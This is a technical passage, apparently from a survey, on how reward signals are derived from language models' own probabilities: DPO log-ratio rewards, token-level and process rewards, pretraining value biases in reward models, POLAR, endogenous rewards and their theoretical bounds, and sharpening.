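The best response has become the least likely, and the average reward is lower than before training. RLHF with an accurate reward model would find the last row. DPO would move θ in the right direction if most comparisons were between the first two responses, but more data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the example already assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation.

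This example proves that the failure is possible, but real networks are much more flexible, so it doesn't show how large the failure usually is. AuxDPO, the proposed fix, gives every response in the training data an extra adjustable score, which absorbs the part of the reward that the language model can't express. A penalty keeps these scores from changing the solution that RLHF would reach. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, before training on general preference data, 27.1% after training with DPO, and 39.3% after training with AuxDPO. These gains are consistent with the diagnosis, although the extra scores may also help by absorbing careless labels.

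*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a method for learning from preferences without assuming that a logistic function, or any other particular function, links scores to choices. Its theorems still require a network that can represent the exact optimum. If the network can't, according to the paper, the model that fits the preferences best may not be the best one to use.

### Rewards for single tokens

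The log-likelihood of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the log-ratio reward is one too:

β · log [p(y)/ref(y)] = Σ β · log [p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

A model trained only on judgements of whole responses therefore supplies a score for every token. Suppose A, B and C are each two tokens long, A and B begin with "Yes", and C begins with "No". The reference model starts with "Yes" 80% of the time, and the optimum for β = 1 does so 47.1% of the time. The token rewards are:

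| Response | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.530 | −0.497 | −1.027 |
| B | −0.530 | 0.503 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.973 | 0 | 0.973 |

"Yes" has a negative score because it rules out C, the best response. To make this precise, define the value of an unfinished response as β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's ways of completing it. Before the first token, the value is β · log Z, or 1.027. It falls to 0.497 after "Yes" and rises to 2 after "No". Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show in *From r to Q* that, at the optimum,

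token's log-ratio reward = reward earned at that token + value after it − value before it

In the example, people reward only the finished response, so "Yes" earns no reward and its score is 0.497 − 1.027 = −0.530. The value of a finished response is zero. When the scores are summed over a whole response, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is the total reward minus the starting value. The starting value is the same for all responses to the prompt.

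Any other function of the unfinished text would cancel in the same way. We could add three points to "Yes" and take three points from whichever token follows it, and the totals, the predicted preferences and the optimal model would all stay the same. Researchers call such a change reward shaping. Comparisons of whole responses therefore can't show how the reward is divided among the tokens. The log ratio gives one of many possible divisions, in which a token scores well if it improves the prospects of the response.

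To test whether these scores are informative, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a correct summary of a forum post about a job offer and inserted two errors, a salary of $250,000 and a management position. The token rewards of a model trained with DPO singled out both errors and stayed about the same elsewhere. This is encouraging, but a handful of examples can't show how often the method works. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024), which also reads token rewards from DPO, notes that the accuracy of these rewards depends on the quality of the training data. Its method also has to assume that the reward for a response is a weighted sum of the rewards for its tokens.

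By the same algebra, the response with the best combination of reward and reference log-likelihood is also the most likely response under the optimal model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested this with beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most likely ones. Keeping five candidates raised win rates on summaries by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell, which is a common sign that a search is exploiting errors in a reward.

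### Process rewards and the trouble with prefixes

A computer can often check whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right, but not which step went wrong. Process reward models score each step, and training them normally requires labels for individual steps, which are expensive. A method called Implicit PRM avoids the need for these labels by training a model so that the logistic function of a response's total log-ratio reward predicts whether its final answer is correct. Developers then use the running total of this reward after each step to score the solution so far.

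*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a mismatch in this method. Training constrains only the total for a finished response, while developers use the totals for prefixes, the unfinished parts of a response. In the two-token example, suppose the only data are comparisons between B and C, in which people choose C 73% of the time. A model trained with DPO can match them by raising the probability of "No" from 0.2 to 0.405 and changing nothing else. It can also match them by leaving the first token's probabilities unchanged and lowering the probability of B's second token after "Yes" from 0.375 to 0.138. The first solution penalizes B's first token, and the second penalizes its last. Accurate totals for every possible response would leave only one allocation, but no real dataset comes close to providing them, so accidents of formatting can influence the scores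 of individual steps.

Their fix keeps the log ratio but trains it on prefixes, so that the average log ratio up to each token predicts whether the finished answer will be correct. Each prefix gets the label of the solution it came from, so a good step in a failed solution is labeled a failure. Over many solutions, the labels for a prefix average out to the chance of success from that prefix, at least for the model that wrote the continuations.

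Gao and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks. The first, ProcessBench, tests whether a reward model can locate errors in a solution and is scored out of 100. In the second, the reward model picked one of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to a problem, and the table gives the average percentage of correct picks.

| Starting model | Locating errors: DPO | Implicit PRM | Prefix training | Picking solutions: DPO | Implicit PRM | Prefix training |
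|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 | 26.3 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 | 19.9 | 20.3 | 20.7 |

Prefix training helps much more with locating errors than with picking solutions, as the diagnosis predicts. Some of this gap may be due to format, because the ProcessBench solutions had a different format from the training data, whereas the solutions to pick from came from the same model as the training data. A further experiment provides better evidence that prefixes matter. Giving more weight to early prefixes improved error location on both small models tested, and giving more weight to late ones improved the choice of finished solutions.

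Poor token rewards can also worsen the results of reinforcement learning. Qwen3-0.6B averaged 14.5% on five mathematics tests after training with the answer checker alone. Adding rewards from Implicit PRM lowered this to 13.3%, and adding rewards from prefix training raised it to 16.3%. Adding the prefix-training rewards made almost no difference for Llama-3.2-3B, which averaged 9.9% with them and 9.8% with the checker alone.

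### Any two models define a reward

Nothing in the algebra requires that anyone trained one of the models from the other. Take two language models, p₁ and p₂, that give positive probability to the same responses. Then p₂ is exactly the KL-regularised optimum for the reference model p₁ and the reward

r(y) = β · log [p₂(y)/p₁(y)] + constant

This works for every positive β, because the reward grows in proportion to the penalty. Swapping the models reverses the sign of every log ratio. For example, the reward that would turn q back into the reference model gives 1.027 to A and −0.973 to C.

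A reward of this kind describes how two models differ, whether because of deliberate training, different web pages in their training data, or chance. It therefore need not reflect anyone's preferences. It is useful for studying models because researchers can apply the methods they use on reward models to the difference between any two language models.

### Values that reward models inherit

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They started with two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the reward model built from Gemma, Google's family of open models, scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built from Meta's Llama favored variants of "Freedom".

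To test whether this pattern was general, the researchers took ten leading open reward models, four built from Gemma and six from Llama. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and had each model score words from a dictionary compiled by psychologists. The dictionary separates agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), from communion words, which concern relationships ("friends", "love").

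For the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. The Llama-based models still had more communion than agency tokens among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. For the Gemma-based models, the averages were 5 and 0.

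The same split appears in the language models that the reward models are built on. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 nouns by their log-probabilities under Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Agency words ranked higher under Llama and communion words ranked higher under Gemma, both before and after the models were trained to follow instructions. The bias therefore predates any preference data that the reward models' developers used.

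The researchers next treated the difference between the two language models as a reward and looked for the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. Raw log ratios were useless for this because improbable tokens swamped them. If one model gives a nonsense token a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other gives it 10⁻⁷, its log ratio is 11.5. A word with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 has a log ratio of only 1.1, although that difference is plain to any user. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

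score(y) = ½ · [p₁(y) + p₂(y)] · log [p₂(y)/p₁(y)]

The nonsense token now scores about 0.0000006 and the word 0.44. To check the method, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "duty". They then tried eight scores for detecting the change. Four of them ranked all ten words at the top when the prompt had the same format as in training. The weighted score was one of these four, and it was also one of the two that did best without that format. They preferred it to the other of those two because swapping the models reverses its sign but doesn't change its size.

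When the score was computed from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked highest of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" ranked second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. The researchers then paired all three sizes of Gemma 2 with seven Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size. These 21 results aren't independent, because they involve only ten models and a single prompt. The weighted score is also no longer a reward in the original sense, because multiplying p₁ by its exponential doesn't give p₂.

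To test whether preference data can remove the bias, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. Larger datasets reduced it further, and they estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the difference between these two models.

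That figure doesn't apply to other cases. Reward models built from Alibaba's Qwen models favoured communion even more than Gemma's, and a gap remained after more than 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training, however, was designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved the bias too.

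These findings complicate the idea that a reward model's scores estimate the annotators' log-probabilities. Where comparisons are scarce, the scores also depend on the network that training started from. As a result, a base model's leanings can enter alignment training twice. Suppose a reward model's score is the annotators' score, r(y), plus c times the log-probability under the reference model. The optimum is then proportional to

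ref(y)^(1 + c/β) · exp(r(y)/β)

With β = 0.1, a c of only 0.05 raises the exponent on the reference model from 1 to 1.5. A stronger KL penalty would reduce the part of the exponent that comes from the reward, but it would also keep the trained model closer to the reference model.

### A network that recognises models

Computing a log ratio requires the probabilities that both models give to a response. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* with a method called POLAR, which trains a network to predict from the text alone whether two responses came from the same model. The POLAR reward model takes a prompt, a reference response and a candidate, and scores the candidate higher the more it seems to come from the same source as the reference.

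The first stage needs no human judgements. Many language models answer the same prompts. For each prompt, training takes two responses from one model, a₁ and a₂, and one from another, b, and minimises

−log σ(r(a₁, a₂) − r(a₁, b))

where the first response in each bracket is the reference. This is the usual loss for reward models, with shared authorship in place of human preference. It also leads back to a log ratio. By the same reasoning that recovers p* from comparisons, the best possible score with a large pool of models is, up to a constant, roughly

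log [probability of the candidate under the models likely to have written the reference / its average probability over the pool]

Whether responses share an author doesn't show how good they are, so a second stage adds human judgement. People rank three responses to a prompt, and the best one becomes the reference. The network then learns to score the second-best response above the worst. During reinforcement learning, the developer supplies a good reference response for each prompt, and the language model receives reward for responses that the network scores as similar to the reference.

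Dou and colleagues first tested how well POLAR predicts human rankings. Given the top-ranked response as a reference, the 7-billion-parameter version ranked the second-best response above the third for 81.0% of science and technology questions, compared with 54.8% for the best conventional reward model. For creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. The researchers also tested the conventional models with the reference in the prompt and reported whichever result was better, so access to the reference alone doesn't explain these gaps.

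They then used the reward models in reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 47.4% on 20 benchmarks before training, 49.6% after training with WorldPM, a conventional reward model of 72 billion parameters, and 56.3% with POLAR. Qwen2.5 32B went from 64.5% to 67.2% with WorldPM and 70.5% with POLAR. Here only POLAR had access to the reference responses, which gives it an advantage unrelated to recognising models. An experiment with InternLM3 8B helps to separate the two:

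| Training of InternLM3 8B | Average over 20 benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| Imitating the reference responses directly | 56.4 |
| Conventional reward model, same human rankings | 59.7 |
| Adding reference responses | 60.8 |
| Adding the first stage as well (POLAR) | 63.2 |

The reference responses add about one point and the first stage about 2.4. Imitating the references adds nothing, so the gain comes from using them to grade the model's own attempts. Without the first stage, the reward models still predict human rankings competitively, and the deficit appears mainly in language models trained with them.

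The first stage also improves predictably with size. In tests on networks with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss on new data was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.0425, so a network ten times as large has a loss about 9% lower. Since this stage needs only generated text, developers can expand its training data far more cheaply than they can collect more human comparisons. To score responses, however, POLAR needs a good reference response for every prompt, and because it scores by resemblance to that reference, it may undervalue an equally good answer of a different kind.

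## Reading a reward from one model's own probabilities

A log-ratio reward requires two language models, but Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that one is enough. They claim that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model, whose output they call the endogenous reward. If they are right, developers could read out this reward without further training or the expensive work of collecting preference comparisons.

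### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The argument is based on inverse reinforcement learning, which reverses the usual task of finding behaviour that earns a given reward. The task is instead to find a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Here the experts are the people who wrote the training text.

Many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything, for instance, makes every behaviour equally good. A standard version of the method therefore looks for the reward r that maximises

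average reward of the expert's responses − max over p of [average reward under p + α · H(p)]

where H(p) is the entropy of a language model p and α is a positive number. A reward does well if the expert's responses earn nearly as much as the best p could earn, with credit for variety included. Zero for everything does badly, because a p that produces random text then gets the maximum credit for variety.

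The p that maximises the expression in brackets is proportional to exp(r(y)/α), and the maximum is α log Σ exp(r(y)/α). Subtracting this maximum from r(y) leaves α log p(y). The whole expression is therefore α times the average log-likelihood of the expert's responses, which is what next-token training maximises.

Li and colleagues carry this out token by token. Call the prompt and the tokens so far the state, s. The network computes a score for each possible next token, a, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Li and colleagues read each score as an action value, Q(s, a), which in reinforcement learning means the reward for an action plus what the agent can still earn after it. With α = 1, the value of a state is

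V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. If s′ is the state after adding token a, then Q(s, a) is the token's reward plus V(s′), so

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

One pass of the network over a text supplies all the scores this needs.

In the running example, A and B begin with "Yes", C begins with "No", and each has two tokens. Suppose the reference model gives "Yes" a score of 1.386 and "No" a score of 0. The exponentials are 4 and 1, so "Yes" has a probability of 80% and the value of the prompt is log 5, or 1.609. Suppose also that, after "Yes", the tokens that complete A and B have scores of 1.609 and 1.099. Their exponentials are 5 and 3, so the value after "Yes" is log 8, or 2.079. After "No", the only possible token has a score of 0, so the value is 0. The value after the second token is also 0, because nothing follows it.

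| Response | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.386 − 2.079 = −0.693 | 1.609 | 0.916 |
| B | 1.386 − 2.079 = −0.693 | 1.099 | 0.405 |
| C | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The endogenous reward ranks A first and C last. The explicit reward model in this example gave them 0 and 2, the opposite order.

### Reported results

The main test used RM-Bench, a benchmark on which a reward model picks the better of two responses. Li and colleagues read the endogenous reward from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared it with explicit reward models and with the same Qwen model prompted to judge the responses. The table gives the percentage of correct picks, and guessing would get 50%.

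| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron reward model, 340B | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Qwen as yes-or-no judge | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Qwen as pairwise judge | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 51.7 | 61.4 |

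The endogenous reward's average matches that of the best explicit reward model, which is impressive for a method that needs no training of its own. Nearly all of its advantage comes from chat, and Skywork's model does better on the other three subjects. On hard pairs, the endogenous reward does no better than guessing.

A second benchmark, Multifaceted-Bench, covers a wide range of individual preferences. The endogenous reward picked correctly 59.3% of the time on average, against 56.9% for the best judge. Li and colleagues also showed that a prompt can steer the reward. They used comparisons from four fields, each with its own standard for a good answer, and put a description of one field in the prompt. Accuracy on the academic comparisons was 76.9% with the academic description but 32.0% with the description for literature and art.

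Finally, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward. Its average over five mathematics tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, with gains of 1.4 to 10.7 points on the individual tests. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) independently report in *LC-ERD* that training on the endogenous reward raised Qwen2.5-72B from 46.2% to 53.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

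### The error bounds

Li and colleagues prove two bounds, the first of which is on the error in predicted preferences. H now denotes the number of tokens in a response, and ε is the model's largest error, measured against the expert, in the log-probability of any token in any context. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the preference probabilities computed from the endogenous reward differ from those computed from the true reward by at most αHε/2. For a 100-token response with α = 1, the bound is 50 percentage points when ε is 0.01. When ε is 0.02, it is 100 points, which is no restriction because two probabilities can't differ by more than that.

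The second bound compares two models by how much true reward they lose relative to the expert. One imitates the expert by next-token prediction. The other maximises the endogenous reward read from the first. If each token's true reward lies between 0 and 1, the proofs give

loss of the imitator ≤ (√2/2) · H(H + 1) · ε

loss of the reward maximiser ≤ 2αHε

With the same numbers, the imitator could lose up to 71 of 100 possible points, and the maximiser up to 2. The imitator's bound grows with the square of the length because an early mistake leads it into contexts where it makes more mistakes. These are worst cases, and ε is a maximum over every context, so neither figure is a forecast for a real model.

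The assumption behind both bounds, that the expert's behaviour is optimal for the true reward plus α times entropy, matters more than their size. Under this assumption, the expert's probability for a response is proportional to exp(r(y)/α), so the true reward is α times the response's log-likelihood under the expert, plus a constant. *Beyond RLHF* makes the same assumption about its target model, with γ in place of α. The theorems behind these bounds can't show that log-likelihood measures quality, because they already define quality as the expert's log-likelihood.

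It also explains how the maximiser can beat the imitator. Without an entropy term, the policy that earns the most endogenous reward always gives the model's most likely response. Suppose the model has copied the expert perfectly and gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The true rewards are then −0.693, −1.204 and −1.609, up to a constant. The expert averages −1.030, while a model that always answers A gets −0.693, because under the theorem the most likely response has the highest true reward.

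### The total is the log-likelihood

A token's log-probability is its score minus the value of the state, Q(s, a) − V(s). The token reward can therefore also be written as

r(s, a) = log p(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

As with log-ratio rewards, the intermediate values cancel over a complete response, which leaves

total reward = log p(y) + V(prompt) − V(after the last token)

In the example, subtracting the prompt's value of 1.609 from the totals 0.916, 0.405 and 0 gives the logarithms of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Responses to the same prompt share this initial value, and the final value is zero by convention. Ranking complete responses by endogenous reward therefore gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood, with the same bias towards short responses.

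The value assigned after the last token doesn't affect how responses are ranked, as long as it is the same for every response. Li and colleagues' formula for a complete response contains only the log-likelihood and the prompt's value, which amounts to setting this final value to zero. Setting all the scores after the last token to zero would instead make the final value log 50,000, or 10.8, for a vocabulary of that size, which is also the same for every response. But a program that ran the network once more after the end-of-text token and used the resulting scores would subtract a different amount from each response, which could change the ranking.

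Discounting is a bigger problem. Li and colleagues multiplied each token's reward by a weight that shrinks along the response, on the grounds that early tokens influence later ones. On Multifaceted-Bench and in the mathematics training, each weight was 0.95 times the one before. The 100th token therefore had 0.6% of the first token's weight, and the first 20 tokens had about 64% of the total weight in a long response. On RM-Bench the factor was 0.93, with a minimum weight of 0.03.

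These weights nearly remove the penalty for length. If every token has a probability of 0.8, doubling the length from 100 to 200 tokens doubles the log-likelihood penalty, but with a factor of 0.95 the weighted sum only changes from −4.44 to −4.46. The weights also stop the intermediate values from cancelling. The benchmark results therefore use a different score from the one in the theorems. This score is closer to the likelihood of a response's opening plus a weighted mixture of the intermediate values that remain.

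### Token rewards are not unique

Those leftover values depend on a constant in each state that next-token training doesn't determine. Adding the same constant to all the scores in a state multiplies their exponentials by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same whatever the constant is.

The token rewards do change. Subtracting 2.079 from both scores after "Yes" brings the value there to zero. The reward for "Yes" rises from −0.693 to 1.386, and the rewards for the tokens that follow it fall by 2.079 each. "Yes" now has a higher reward than "No" instead of a lower one, although the model would write the same text. The totals are still 0.916, 0.405 and 0.

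With discounting, even the totals change. If we add 20 to both scores after "Yes" and apply a factor of 0.95 to the second token, "Yes" loses 20 points and the second token gains only 19. A and B therefore each lose a point, and C moves from last place to first. This shift is contrived, but it shows that the model's probabilities don't determine a discounted total.

Chen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in an appendix, arguing that a model has to normalise its scores over a finite vocabulary at every step and that this "effectively eliminates the reward ambiguity". But normalisation causes the ambiguity, because dividing by the sum removes the constant. They also call the recovered reward the unique one of minimal norm, roughly the smallest that fits the data. A rule of that kind could pick out one reward, but next-token training doesn't impose it, and their formula uses whatever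 scores the network produces. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) independently derive the same kind of reward and correctly state that it is unique only up to reward shaping.

One could settle the matter by setting every value to zero. Each token's reward would then be its log-probability, which is well defined and requires no theory of inverse reinforcement learning.

### What training on this reward can gain

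Suppose we train a new model, q, to maximise the endogenous reward of the original model, p, plus entropy, with α = 1 as before. Up to the prompt's constant, the objective is

average of log p(y) under q + H(q) = −KL(q ‖ p)

When the reward is a response's log-probability under the original model p, and the objective adds the entropy of the trained model q, the objective reaches its maximum when q equals p, so perfect training would return the original model. Any improvement has to come from leaving out the entropy term or giving it less weight, which concentrates probability on responses that were already likely.

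A KL penalty has this effect. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, show that maximising a model's own log-likelihood minus β · KL(q ‖ p) gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + 1/β)

At β = 1 this squares the probabilities, and A, B and C go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. Li and colleagues used a β of 0.01 in their mathematics training. Without discounting, the exponent at the optimum would be 101, and a response that started 10% less likely than another would end up about 42,000 times less likely. In practice, training stops well short of the optimum, and pushing towards it risks collapse.

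Li and colleagues also argue that repeating the process can't help, because the improved model is already optimal for the reward. This is true if the first round trains the model to always give its single most likely response. It is also true with a matching entropy term, but then the first round doesn't change the model either. With a KL penalty, a second round starting from the new model concentrates the probabilities further. Two rounds at β = 1 raise the original probabilities to the fourth power, before normalization, and bring A's probability to 87%.

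Concentrating a model's probability on its most likely responses adds no information, but it can still be useful. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls this sharpening and argues that it helps because a model can easily compute the likelihood of a given response, while finding the most likely response is intractable in the worst case. The researchers drew 50 responses to each question and kept the most likely one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. For Phi-3.5-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, correct solutions to MATH problems had noticeably higher likelihoods under the model than incorrect ones.

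Whether sharpening helps depends on that relationship. If α now stands for the power to which we raise the probabilities, then

rate of change of average true reward as α grows = covariance of true reward and log p(y)

where both the average and the covariance are taken under the sharpened distribution. Tomihari and Sato use this covariance to characterise the gain. For tasks with right and wrong answers, it is positive when correct responses have a higher average log-likelihood than incorrect ones, the gap that *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses to decide whether sharpening is beneficial. In the running example the covariance is negative, because the best response is the least likely. Squaring the probabilities lowers the average score from 0.70 to 0.45.

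The evidence on reasoning tasks is mixed. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that sampling from a sharpened distribution, without training, gave single-attempt results about as good as those of a leading reinforcement learning method. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that such samplers never get close to their target distribution. A much simpler procedure, which periodically copies the likeliest unfinished responses and drops the rest, largely reproduced their gains. Talwar and colleagues then trained models directly towards the fourth power of their own probabilities. The gains were noisy and exceeded those of ordinary low-temperature sampling only when the original model already suited the task.

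Sharpening could therefore explain Li and colleagues' 5.8-point gain in mathematics even if the model contains no general judge of quality. In their sample solution, the untrained model drifts into Python code and nonsense, while the trained one answers concisely. A model can improve in this way just by sticking to its most usual kind of answer. The experiment needed a comparison with other rewards but had none, and Tomihari and Sato cite work in which even random rewards improved performance. In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) add that some reported gains from self-generated rewards may come from test questions that leaked into the training data.

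### Whose behaviour counts as expert

Pan and colleagues list two conditions for the derivation. Each token must fully determine the next state, which is trivially true of text, and the training text must show near-optimal expert behaviour.

Most web text doesn't meet the second condition. Its writers wanted different things, and many of them were wrong. If 60% of the relevant texts repeat a misconception and 40% state the truth, in sentences that are otherwise equally likely, the endogenous reward of the misconception is higher by log 1.5, or 0.405, and squaring the probabilities raises its share from 60% to 69%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method could amplify a model's biases and suggest occasional corrections from people or fixed rules. Chen and colleagues call the problem "mimetic bias", meaning that the reward follows statistical likelihood instead of logical truth. Their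 own method raised Qwen2.5-72B to 65.2% on MATH, compared with 53.9% for the endogenous reward alone. But it also filters solutions by whether the final answer is correct, which requires the kind of outside information that the endogenous reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

Curated demonstrations are a better fit, because someone has selected them as good answers. *Beyond Imitation* covers only this case. It fine-tunes four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a public dataset, then trains them further on rewards read from the fine-tuned models. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the further-trained model's answers to the fine-tuned model's on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. A rate of 50% means no improvement.

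| Reward | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-likelihood | 49.8 | 46.6 | 44.5 | 50.6 |
| Log-likelihood with value terms | 58.8 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 63.5 |
| Log ratio to a half-trained copy | 60.6 | 57.3 | 61.0 | 66.7 |

Plain log-likelihood was useless or harmful as a reward even with good demonstrations, which *Beyond Imitation* attributes to the fact that it favors short answers. The best reward came from comparing the finished model with a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning, which again requires two models. With that reward, discounting lowered the win rate for all four models.

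The middle row is puzzling because it has the same formula as the endogenous reward, so it should give complete responses the same totals as the top row, apart from a constant for each prompt. The value terms also leave the average update unchanged in this training algorithm. The gap of 8 to 13 points must therefore come from noise in the updates or from details of the procedure, such as how it treats responses cut off at the length limit.

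Likelihood doesn't reliably measure quality, even when the demonstrations are good. The theory requires an expert who gives one answer twice as often as another exactly when its reward is higher by α · log 2. But real experts repeat familiar phrasings out of habit, and an answer with several equally good wordings has its probability divided among them.

The RM-Bench result is even less direct evidence for the original claim. Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preferences, using DPO and reinforcement learning. The formula for q implies that the log-likelihood under a model trained this way is the reference log-likelihood plus r(y)/β and a constant. Some of the accuracy on chat may therefore come from the human or AI judgements used in that training, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of next-token prediction.

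### Asking the model to judge

The same network can also act as a judge, as in the RM-Bench comparison, where it is given a question and a response and asked whether the response is good, yes or no. Li and colleagues treat such judging as a special case of their reward, in which the scored text is the single word "yes".

Because the response is now part of the prompt, its own probability no longer counts toward the score, so the score doesn't directly penalize responses that are long or could be worded in many ways. The model can give a rare sentence a high score if it has learned that "yes" tends to follow good answers to such questions. It can give a low score to a common misconception if it also learned from texts that correct it.

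When two responses answer the same prompt, V(prompt) is the same for both and cancels when their rewards are compared. A judge's prompt contains the response being judged, so V(prompt) can differ between responses, and the raw endogenous rewards for "yes" aren't comparable. Developers have to use either the probability of "yes" or the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no", in which V(prompt) cancels.

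On RM-Bench, the yes-or-no judge did worse than the endogenous reward on average but better on mathematics and on hard pairs, where familiarity is presumably a poorer guide. A third judge, which scored each response from 1 to 10, averaged 44.2%, below chance, probably because many pairs received equal scores. Pan and colleagues note that AI judges also tend to prefer their own output and that the order of the responses can affect their choice.

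The field descriptions that steered the endogenous reward fall between these two uses, because they change the prompt but the model still scores the response itself. An academic description makes academic prose more likely, so it raises the reward for answers in that style, whether or not they are correct.

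## Testing an extracted reward on unseen comparisons

A reward read from a language model's probabilities is useful only if it correctly ranks responses that were not in its training data. Researchers usually check this on held-out pairs, which are comparisons set aside before training. Accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward, counting ties as half, so guessing scores 50%.

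A second measure is the reward margin, which is the absolute difference between the two rewards in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the test. Researchers divide by the standard deviation because reward scales are arbitrary. If two responses score 3 and 1 and the standard deviation is 2, the margin is 1. The margin doesn't depend on which response was preferred, so it can be large even when the reward ranks the pair incorrectly.

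Held-out pairs from the same source as the training data are the easiest test. A harder test changes the wording but keeps the meaning, for example by paraphrasing or translating the responses. Another changes the subject, for example from chat in training to mathematics in testing.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used all of these tests to compare explicit reward models with log-ratio rewards. Both rewards in each pair were trained from the same language model, on the same comparisons, with the same Bradley–Terry loss. They differed only in the last step of the calculation. The explicit reward came from an added output, and the log-ratio reward came from comparing the trained model's likelihoods with the starting model's.

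### Earlier comparisons

Earlier work disagreed about which kind of reward is better. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reported results that favored models trained with DPO, except on a section made from older preference datasets. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO models beat explicit reward models trained on the same preference data. The DPO models were 57.5% to 62.1% accurate, depending on the dataset, and the paper tentatively attributed their advantage to the reference model.

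Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found the opposite when the test data differed from the training data. The two kinds of reward fitted the training data about equally well, but the log-ratio reward's accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at most across five such tests. Razin and colleagues set out to explain this gap.

### Generating and verifying

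One explanation is that writing a good answer is harder than recognising one. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* argues that DPO generalises worse because it directly learns to generate answers, whereas an explicit reward model only has to tell good answers from bad ones.

Razin and colleagues prove that a log-ratio reward can rank answers correctly without the model learning to produce correct ones. Suppose every answer to a problem is either correct or incorrect, and we want each correct answer to score δ points higher than each incorrect one. Take the reference model, multiply the probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β), and divide all the probabilities by their new sum, Z. The log-ratio reward is then δ − β · log Z for a correct answer and −β · log Z for an incorrect one, so the gap is exactly δ. Since Z is at least one,

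chance of a correct answer ≤ exp(δ/β) · chance under the reference model

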